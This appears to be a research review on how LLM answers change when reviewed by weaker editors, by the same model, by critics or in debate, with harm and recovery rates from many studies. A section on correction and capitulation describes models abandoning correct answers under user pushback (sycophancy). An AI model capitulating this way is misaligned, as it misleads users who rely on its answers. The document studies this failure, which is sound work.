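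This also explains why a larger gap in ability does more damage. Accuracy fell significantly in 10 of the 13 pairs where the models' solo scores were at least 14 points apart, but in only 12 of the 35 closer pairs. The weaker editors in the far-apart pairs kept 87% of the author's correct answers, compared with 84% in the closer pairs, but they faced about twice as many questions that only the author could answer. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on code by 12 points.

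When the author and editor models had similar ability, helpful editors differed from harmful ones in how often they preserved the author's correct answers. Zhang and Shrestha compared the pairs in which review helped with those in which it hurt. Both groups of editors contributed their own correct answers about equally often (23% and 25% of the time), but the helpful editors preserved 92% of the correct answers that only the author had, while the harmful ones preserved 72%.

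The prompt's instruction to retain a correct solution may not explain the lower harm rates. Zhang and Shrestha gave two of the weaker editors a different prompt, which dropped that instruction and asked them to solve the problem before comparing the two solutions. The gains changed little, from 0.6 and 2.0 points to 1.0 and 2.2. But this test covered only two pairs, and neither prompt presumes an error, whereas Ning and colleagues' does. Other differences may also have contributed. Zhang and Shrestha's editors read full worked solutions, had room to reason at length, and were never more than 40 points behind the author, whereas GPT-4o-mini was 55 points behind Gemini.

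Nearly all of these runs used models that answer without an extended reasoning stage. In a small check with reasoning turned on, three Qwen3 models reviewed one another on 500 mathematics questions, and every result was within one point of the stronger model's own score. But each model already got 96% to 98% right, so there was little for review to change. There seems to be no comparable mathematics or science test of the strongest models from late 2026.

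### Programming, an apparent exception

Ning and colleagues also tested their models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,054 competitive programming problems, where the weaker editors appeared to help. The share of Gemini's programs that passed the tests rose from 43.7% to 51.6% after review by GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini's share rose from 59.5% to 64.6% after review by Flash Lite.

The paper's starting scores are questionable, however. Gemini solved 86.0% of the problems when it received the review prompt and an empty stub, but only 43.1% with the plain prompt in the same set of runs. For GPT-5-mini, the scores were 87.0% and 61.1%. The stub contains no hint of an algorithm, so both models must be able to solve many more problems than they did with the plain prompt.

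Ning and colleagues suggest that a stub leads the model to finish a complete submission, including the code that reads input and prints output, when it might otherwise write something that doesn't run properly. A stub without the function name the problem asked for worked nearly as well, so the name added little. But they never tested the stub with the plain prompt, or the review prompt without a draft. The improvement could therefore come from the stub or from the instruction to check carefully for errors.

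For Flash Lite, this could account for most of the gain. Flash Lite solved 52.2% of the problems alone and 61.4% when reviewing an empty stub, which is more than GPT-5-mini's 59.5%. GPT-5-mini's real drafts added only 3.2 points to that.

The stub didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which solved 28.2% of the problems alone and 26.5% with the stub, so it reached 51.6% by using Gemini's programs. It must have repaired at least 83 that had failed. A model this weak is unlikely to have found so many correct algorithms that Gemini had missed. More likely, many of Gemini's programs had sound logic and a superficial fault that a weak editor could fix. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't sort the repairs by type.

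The result gives little support for using weak editors. Gemini scored 86.0% when given the review prompt and an empty stub, while GPT-4o-mini scored 51.6% when reviewing Gemini's drafts. Even strong editors did worse with a weaker model's drafts than with the stub. Gemini lost 7.9 points with GPT-4o-mini's programs, and GPT-5-mini lost 3.1 with Flash Lite's. GPT-5-mini's loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones, perhaps because it kept faulty structure from the draft that it would not have written itself.

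A later experiment controlled the output format better and got the opposite result. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.7 was the author, and GPT-5.5 was the editor, running in OpenAI's Codex tool. Authors and editors had to put their programs between the same markers, and the same software extracted every program for testing. The editor could not run the code, and its prompt allowed it to return a correct program unchanged.

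Claude alone solved 106 of the problems, and GPT-5.5 alone solved 83. After GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, only 96 passed. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failures (a recovery rate of 30%) and broke 13 of the 106 working programs (a harm rate of 12.3%). The drop is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it comes from one pair of models. But both models are much stronger than those in the other experiments, and Zhang and Shrestha also found that no weaker editor improved on its author in programming.

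Shared markers didn't remove every formatting problem. In one case with the roles reversed, Claude made a failing GPT-5.5 program pass just by removing stray formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading it. Such faults could easily be common in looser experiments, since a few occurred even in this controlled one.

GPT-5.5 was about 2.4 times as likely to fix a failing program as to break a passing one. It needed a ratio of more than 10 to break even when reviewing an author as good as Claude. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) found a similar shortfall in models that reconsidered their own answers after hearing that an expert disagreed. Most of the proprietary models were only 1.1 to 2.9 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one, but they needed a ratio of roughly 5 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the ratio it needed, and its accuracy did not fall.

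### Damage from the rewriting itself

Xiang and colleagues also read a sample of the edited programs. GPT-5.5 tended to discard Claude's structure and start again when it was uncertain. In one problem about running medians, it replaced a working solution based on a sorted list with one based on a different data structure, and the new program failed. Xiang and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, so they offer the pattern as an interpretation. Starting again resembles re-solving a multiple-choice question, except that a program has many more places to introduce a mistake.

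An editor can also damage a long answer while attempting a sensible correction. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used separate Qwen3 models to draft, criticise and rewrite answers. They kept a 32-billion-parameter drafter and critic and tried six sizes of rewriter on five tasks: planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, speeding up programs and completing stories. In 12 of the 30 combinations of rewriter size and task, the final answers scored lower than the unedited drafts. The smallest rewriter, with 0.6 billion parameters, lowered the score on all five tasks.

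The researchers then examined 50 cases in which the smallest rewriter had made a draft worse and the 32-billion-parameter rewriter had done better with the same draft and criticism. In 41 of them, the criticism was not misleading, but the small model changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the small model followed bad advice that the large model ignored. These cases show that a weak rewriter can make a draft worse even when the criticism is good, but because the researchers selected only failures, the counts don't measure how often small rewriters go wrong.

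A weak reviewer has less opportunity to damage a correct answer if it cannot rewrite it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), reviewers could only accept an answer or reject it, which triggered a revision. Accuracy on 100 problems stayed at 52% with a weak reviewer and rose to 64% with a reviewer from a different model family.

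## Self-correction: when editor and author are equally able

Weaker editors do much of their damage on questions they can't answer alone. In self-correction, the same model writes and edits the answer, so the editor is as able as the author and any fall in accuracy must come from the revising itself.

Some answers change just by chance, though. Suppose a model has a probability p of getting a question right, and on its second attempt it ignores its first answer and starts again. The chance of going from right to wrong is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of going from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same on average. A harm rate above zero therefore doesn't prove that reviewing does damage. A clear fall in accuracy is better evidence, because fresh answers alone wouldn't cause one.

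### The 2023 experiments

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of the gains reported in early work on self-correction depended on an answer key. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, and used the feedback to answer again, for up to two rounds. In the earlier experiments, researchers used the key to stop this process as soon as an answer was right. This fixed the harm rate at zero, so accuracy could not fall. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key.

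| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | Without key, one round | Without key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

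On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost at least 49.7% of its correct answers in one round, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Llama-2, an open-weight model, lost at least 30% of its correct answers in mathematics and 41% on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that CommonSenseQA is especially vulnerable because its wrong options often look relevant, so a model reviewing its first choice can easily switch to one of them.

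The gains with the answer key took very little skill. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if a program made up to two random guesses among the remaining four whenever the key rejected an answer, it would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors. That would bring accuracy to about 88%, compared with the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached using the key.

Some other gains came from poor first prompts. In one writing task, the text had to include a set of concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

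Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned these objections into a standard for the field. A fair test starts from the best first answer the model can give and uses no information that would be missing in practice. By this standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting alone could work when the answer splits into parts that are easy to check one by one. Large-scale training also helped, as did reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program.

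### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang ran the largest recent test, the source of the BoolQ harm and recovery rates in the break-even examples. It covers 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can tell if statements about correlations support a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 runs on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Of the 20 BoolQ losses, 12 were under one point. No model gained more than 1.7 points. The worst result came from Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters, which fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score higher on yes-or-no questions, so bad reasoning is an unlikely cause. Unreadable answers, which Zhang scores as wrong, or a tendency to switch answers would explain the drop better.

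The GSM8K gains, including Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5 points despite a 19.1% harm rate, are weak evidence that models can find their own reasoning errors, because many of the first answers in these runs were suspiciously bad. Qwen2.5-72B got 40.9% right at first, but it scored 95.7% on the same test in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4%, while its predecessor scored 71.0% in that earlier study. Zhang's first prompt or output limit probably left many solutions unfinished or unreadable, and the second pass completed them. This is similar to the poor-first-prompt problem from 2023.

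Zhang acknowledges that the study covers only three tests and no commercial frontier models, and that the prompts, output limits and sampling settings differ between runs. Zhang could recheck the individual records for only two of the GSM8K runs. In one of them, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its output limit on 650 of 1,319 first attempts, so the results don't show how it would perform with enough room to finish. Zhang also cautions that we can't tell from the comparison whether reasoning training makes a model better or worse at revising.

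### What a request to review does

Asking a model to look for problems implies that there are some. *MatSciBench* (2025) gives the clearest count of the effects. Five models without an extended reasoning stage revised their answers to materials-science questions, making 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had "fixed" a problem that didn't exist. Accuracy fell more on easy questions (2.6 points) than on hard ones (1.1 points), as the net-change formula predicts.

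The wording of the second prompt matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues tried three versions on Llama3-8B. One asked the question again, another stressed confidence in correct answers, and the third told the model to find errors. The table shows the results for BoolQ, where 62.3% of the model's first answers were correct. The last two accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

| Second prompt | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy after revision |
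|---|---|---|---|
| Question again | 14.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Stress on confidence | 3.9% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
| Find errors | 45.4% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

The error-finding prompt made the model change its answers more readily and less selectively. With this prompt, the model was only 1.4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, compared with 2.1 times with the plain repeat and 2.3 times with the stress on confidence.

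Repeating the question was fairly harmless for other models too. Yang and colleagues tested 11 models on BoolQ, GSM8K and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 cases and fell in 7, including 3 for GPT-4 Turbo. Many of these changes are too small to mean much, but they contrast with the 2023 results of Huang and colleagues, who asked for a review every time and found that accuracy nearly always fell. This suggests that asking a model to criticize its answer does more damage than having it try again.

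Zhang tested wording more systematically by having eleven models revise the same first answers to BoolQ under five prompts, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five. Forceful requests to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. The prompt labeled neutral did the least damage, but it still told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to keep the answer did slightly worse, so a developer can't expect to remove the loss by making that encouragement stronger. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, and the test covers only yes-or-no questions.

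Having the same model check an answer several times doesn't solve the problem either. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* compares three rules, which flag an answer if it fails any, most or all of several checks. The stricter rules gave fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and under every rule the share of correct answers broken was larger than the share of wrong answers fixed.

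Revising can also lower the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Zhang measured this probability for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ before and after the review prompt, and it fell on a substantial share of questions. The model's accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 72.3%. This is a single model, and the measurement doesn't show why the probability changed. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a good first prompt already draws out the model's best answer, so a second prompt with no new information adds little and may pull the model away from that answer. If they are right, self-correction should appear most helpful when the first prompt is poor, and Zhang's GSM8K results are consistent with that.

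### Correction and capitulation

A user who disputes an answer gives a stronger hint that it is wrong. Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that a bare "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). This figure includes both corrections and capitulations.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) introduces SycoLens, a method for separating the answer changes caused by a user's pushback from those the model would have made anyway. It replays a conversation with a question, the model's earlier answer, one line of pushback from the user and a request to answer again. A control version leaves out only the pushback. The difference in the number of changed answers between the two versions shows how many changes the pushback caused.

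Huang and Zhang ran six models on one set of questions with right answers, in which the model tracks two counters through many steps of a small program and says whether one of them ends above a threshold. When the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers far more readily than its right ones, a difference of 51 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up its right answers more readily, by about 17 points.

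The replies suggest why. Sonnet showed calculation in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Most of the replies that recalculated ended with the right answer. Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any calculation, and when it showed none, it switched 98% of the time. Counting only changed answers would make Sonnet's checking and Haiku's switching without visible calculation look like the same weakness.

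A written derivation may protect a correct answer from being abandoned. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's earlier answer with a complete, correct derivation, pushback raised the rate of abandoned answers by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave just the final value and verdict. However, the benefit was uncertain on fresh problems. A derivation with one planted mistake also protected the wrong answer it led to under some forms of pushback. Showing the editor the author's full reasoning is therefore a promising precaution, but it may also make the author's errors more persuasive.

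It's hard to predict from one kind of pushback how a model will react to another. Huang and Zhang also had eleven models judge 240 moral scenarios and measured how often they changed their verdicts, without treating either verdict as correct. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Haiku, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

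Pushback adds another person's view, so these experiments don't measure self-correction directly. Nine of the eleven models also ran with little or no reasoning before the answer. Reasoning seems to help somewhat. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that reasoning versions of models gave in up to 21.6% less than other versions in the same family. However, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models whose reasoning stayed correct under pressure while their final answer changed.

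### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

Even a model that resists pressure has to find its mistakes before it can fix them. Li splits self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the first faulty step, and repairing the solution. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li tested each model on its own wrong solutions. The hints in the table came from the model's own guess at the error's location. In the last column, the model could reflect and try again for up to three rounds.

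| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with hint | Repaired with repeated reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

Detection and repair are different abilities. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its errors but repaired more than a quarter, probably by solving the problem again without noticing the mistake. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's much higher score may not mean it is better at detecting errors. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%, and without a false-alarm rate we can't tell how close GPT-3.5 came to doing that.

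Li says that hints made all three models worse, but the table shows DeepSeek repairing eight errors with a hint and five without. The other two models did get worse. Their guesses about the faulty step may often have been wrong, so their results don't show that an accurate hint would hurt.

Li proposed the error depth hypothesis to explain this pattern. A weaker model makes many shallow mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, which it can fix on a second look. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but more of them come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach, and the model is likely to repeat the same misunderstanding when it reviews its answer.

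The idea is sensible, but Li's evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors. It would have repaired about 8 at the other two models' combined rate, and chance could easily explain a gap of 3. The gap under repeated reflection is too large to be chance. The evidence on types of error is poor because each model classified its own mistakes, including Haiku, which usually failed to detect them. The published percentages for DeepSeek's error types (44%, 33% and 22%) can't be shares of 30 errors, so at least some of its errors are missing from that comparison.

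Yang and colleagues' results allow a broader check because they cover a weaker and a stronger model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT). On GSM8K, the stronger model repaired a smaller share of its errors in three of the four families, as Li would predict, but on MMLU and BoolQ it repaired a larger share in three of the four. The hypothesis may therefore hold for school mathematics but not in general.

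Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, provide another test, with six models and 1,360 problems about cause and effect. For wrong answers, they compared feedback on the outcome alone with a critique of the model's causal reasoning. Given only outcome feedback, GPT-5.2 repaired 24.5% of about 50 errors, while the less accurate GPT-3.5 repaired 91.4%. That fits the hypothesis, but other results don't. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the most accurate of the six, repaired all 12 of its errors, and GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash yet repaired far fewer. Some models may have high repair rates because they readily change any answer that gets bad feedback.

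With the more specific critique, GPT-5.2 repaired 77.6% of its errors. So it was able to repair most of them, but had lacked a good account of what had gone wrong. However, an answer key was used to select which answers to criticise, so the experiment doesn't show what the same critiques would do to correct answers.

Whether a model catches a mistake also depends on whose mistake it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. The models could evidently fix many of the errors they left uncorrected. A different model might therefore catch more mistakes simply because the draft isn't its own.

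Tsui's natural examples suggest a smaller benefit. When models saw errors from their own earlier work presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The main test used only wrong answers, so it could not detect false alarms, which might increase if a model becomes more critical of other people's text.

### Self-correction in newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more recent models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. The others came from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The harm rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

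| Model | Logical formulas | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5% | 7% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 27% |

The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 cases in the table, although some gains were too small to be significant. Several models still gained accuracy despite very high harm rates because most of their first answers were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got only 11% right on HLE, and many of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second attempt would often miss.

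Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the most informative case for a strong author. It started with more than 80% right on both kinds of BBEH problem and still gained about a point on each. In 2023, GPT-4 lost at least 4.2% of its correct answers in one round on much easier mathematics. The tests and prompts differ, so this isn't a measured trend, but it suggests that the best models now do much less damage when they can check their work. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning, which would leave fewer errors for a second pass to fix.

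Gains still depend on the task. Across the BBEH problem types, they were larger where two judging models rated the answers as easier to verify. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports similar variation on medical exam questions, with modest gains on one test and little benefit or a loss on two others.

Models without extended reasoning can still lose accuracy on hard science questions. In *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 66.5% to 64.5% after it reviewed its own answers. Over three runs it changed 126 answers, and 43 of the new ones were right. Since accuracy still fell, it must have lost about 55 correct answers, a harm rate of roughly 14%. Nilayam and colleagues' claim that fewer than 2% of changes affected correct answers can't be true here, because accuracy would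 then have risen by about seven points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, changed only 5% of its answers on the same test, so it had much less opportunity to do harm.

None of these studies had the strongest models of late 2026 revise their own answers. The evidence supports an improvement on checkable problems, but it doesn't show that the damage has disappeared when a model is unsure and can't easily check its answer.

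A second pass may also be the wrong place to study revision in reasoning models, because they do much of their revising before they give a first answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which R1-32B, a reasoning model, lost a correct answer on a competition mathematics problem when it had a longer reasoning budget. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and abandoned it. On one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, then decided to double-check, wrongly concluded that it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But a test that compares the first answer with a later revision would miss this error, because the model changed 220 to 198 before it gave its first answer.

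## Weaker critics and debate partners

A weaker model can damage a correct answer without rewriting it. If it only comments on the draft, the damage takes two steps: the critic raises a false alarm, and the stronger author changes its answer in response. Let f be the share of correct answers that draw a false alarm, and u the share of those alarms that leave the author with a wrong answer. The harm rate from advice is then

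h = f × u

The recovery rate has the same form. If the critic objects to a share d of the wrong answers, and the author reaches the right answer after a share v of those objections, then

r = d × v

These formulas cover only the changes that advice causes, but an author may also change an answer that nobody criticised. Most studies measure either the critic's objections or the author's response, but not both.

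### How often critics reject correct work

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, written by 12 open-weight models. Experts marked the first faulty step in each solution, if there was one. A critic then had to name that step or declare the whole solution correct.

The experts checked every step because a solution can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. In Omni-MATH, one of the two Olympiad-level sets, 51.8% of the solutions with right final answers contained a faulty step. A critic that objects to one of these solutions may be right, so the false-alarm rate can be measured only on fully correct solutions.

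In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran newer critics, including Qwen3-8B, on the same solutions. The first four numeric columns give the share of fully correct solutions that each critic failed to accept. The last column gives the share of faulty Omni-MATH solutions in which the critic found the first error.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Errors found, Omni-MATH |
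|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 23.4% | 41.6% | 34.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 17.0% | 23.9% | 26.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o rejected about 9% of the correct solutions to school problems and 42% of those in OlympiadBench. The early reasoning model o1-mini rejected far fewer in both sets. Of the two weakest critics, Llama-3.1-8B objected to nearly every solution and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to almost none. The solutions came from models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and most of the critics were stronger than some of those models, so these are false-alarm rates for critics in general.

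The figures for small models also depend on the number of replies used per solution. The Llama and Qwen2.5 rows come from majority votes over eight replies. With a single reply per solution, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted only 20.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions and found none of the errors. Many of its single replies probably contained no usable verdict.

Prompting a weak critic to be more critical can make it much worse. When Zhou's team gave Qwen3-1.7B such a prompt, the share of MATH errors it found rose from 14.5% to 18.0%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 84.2% to 58.4%. The same prompt improved both rates for the larger Qwen3-8B, so the harm seems to depend on whether the critic has the skill to find more real errors.

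Zhou and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's false alarms and found that it often treated a matter of style or wording as a mistake in reasoning. In one case it flagged a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because the diagram didn't make clear which side was the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way.

They also found that a signal inside the model just before it wrote about a step partly determined whether it would accept that step. Pushing this signal toward leniency removed up to 56.5% of the false alarms on MATH. Much of the written criticism may therefore justify a verdict the model was already inclined to give, so a detailed objection is weak evidence that the critic has checked anything.

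Critics of computer code have similar faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's study of a model called CriticGPT, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs, then rated critiques of those programs. Longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. A more thorough review is therefore likely to raise more false alarms as well as find more bugs. Because these programs all contained a planted bug, the ratings don't show how often the critic would object to clean code.

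*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judged that correct programs failed to meet their written requirements, and did so more often when the prompt asked for an explanation and a proposed correction. This is a problem for anyone who wants advice, because the explanation and correction are its most useful parts. Asking for them may have the same effect as telling a model to find errors in its own answer.

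### Why strong authors are hard to criticise

An earlier study by the same lead author, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), covers weak models judging strong models' solutions. The researchers had 15 models solve 4,444 mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers.

Mistakes by stronger models were much harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so a critic that checks whether each line follows from the previous one will find nothing wrong with the rest of the solution.

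Critics misjudged correct solutions for a different reason. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one given, so a critic that got the problem wrong would reject a correct solution for disagreeing with its answer. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms contained a mistake of this kind. This is similar to a weak editor overwriting an answer to a question it can't solve.

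An unfamiliar method probably makes such false alarms more likely. If a critic can't follow the author's argument, it has little to rely on except its own answer and its sense of what a solution should look like. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't vary the method while holding the problem fixed.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. This pattern would occur if critics recognize correct steps more reliably when the argument resembles their own, but GPT-5's solutions may have been harder to check for other reasons.

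In *Hard2Verify*, weaker critics failed mainly by accepting nearly every step in solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

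A critic like this does little damage but is also of little use. Making it stricter brings the false alarms back. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Qwen3-8B judged the same proofs with reasoning turned on. A more critical prompt raised the share of errors it found from 12.8% to 18.0%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 94.0% to 78.6%.

In *Variation in Verification*, critics became somewhat more likely to accept a correct solution as the author improved, and the acceptance rate approached 100% for the best authors. This is some evidence that the harm rate falls as authors improve.

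Even so, most of the objections to a strong author's work can be false. Suppose a critic objects to 5% of correct answers, whoever wrote them. If an author is right 60% of the time and the critic catches errors at the 68% rate, the critic would make about 27 justified objections and 3 false ones per 100 answers. If an author is right 95% of the time and the critic catches errors at the 17% rate, the critic would make about 0.9 justified objections and 4.8 false ones per 100 answers, so about 85% of the objections would be wrong.

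The critic's stated confidence could help the author decide which criticisms to accept. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a system that acts on a weak checker's verdict when the checker is confident that an answer is right or wrong, and uses a stronger checker otherwise. According to the paper, a weak checker can be well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match the facts, and still be uninformative. If an author is right 95% of the time, a critic that gave every answer a 95% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the wrong ones.

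### How authors respond to weaker partners

Debate experiments measure how the author responds to objections, though they don't isolate single objections. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. A partner that gives a different answer is in effect objecting to the author's answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran such debates in teams of three, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Alone, the three models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. Each team debated for two rounds and then took a majority vote. The table compares that vote with a vote on the answers given before the debate.

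| Team | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 points | +0.8 points | +0.4 points |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | −0.8 points | −1.6 points | +1.0 points |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 points | −2.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Three Llama | −4.4 points | −3.8 points | −3.4 points |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 points | −8.2 points | −6.8 points |

Two stronger models therefore didn't always protect the team from a weaker one. The losses with GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be due to chance, because each accuracy has a standard error of one to three points. Llama's losses with Mistral are more convincing, since they are large on all three tests. But three copies of Llama lost about half as much when debating one another, so Mistral can account for only about half of the damage.

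Across the debates, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither partner agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce these harmful changes by telling the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. This didn't reliably help, and in many cases the harmful changes increased.

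The original debate prompt may be part of the problem. It asked each model for "an updated answer" using the others' reasoning as advice, without mentioning that the model could keep its first answer. The payoff prompt also asked for an updated answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how much this wording mattered.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had models work out which characters were lying in logic puzzles. They found that majority pressure suppressed independent correction. The models' reasoning ability and the diversity of the team mattered most, while the order of discussion and visible confidence scores made little difference. A single weaker critic may therefore be safer than a panel of equally capable critics.

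Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, separated the partner's effect from the effect of debate itself. They teamed two copies of one model with a different model, the peer, and compared them with a team of three copies of the first model. The figures below are differences between these two teams after one exchange, so they exclude the losses from a model debating itself, such as Llama's.

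In one test, two copies of Gemma-3-12B answered questions from MuSiQue with Qwen-7B as their peer. MuSiQue questions require several facts in sequence. Qwen was 10.78 points less accurate than Gemma, but when Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma reached the right answer 62.5% of the time. Qwen's presence raised Gemma's recovery rate by 9.67 points and its harm rate by 9.25 points, and accuracy rose by only 1.17 points.

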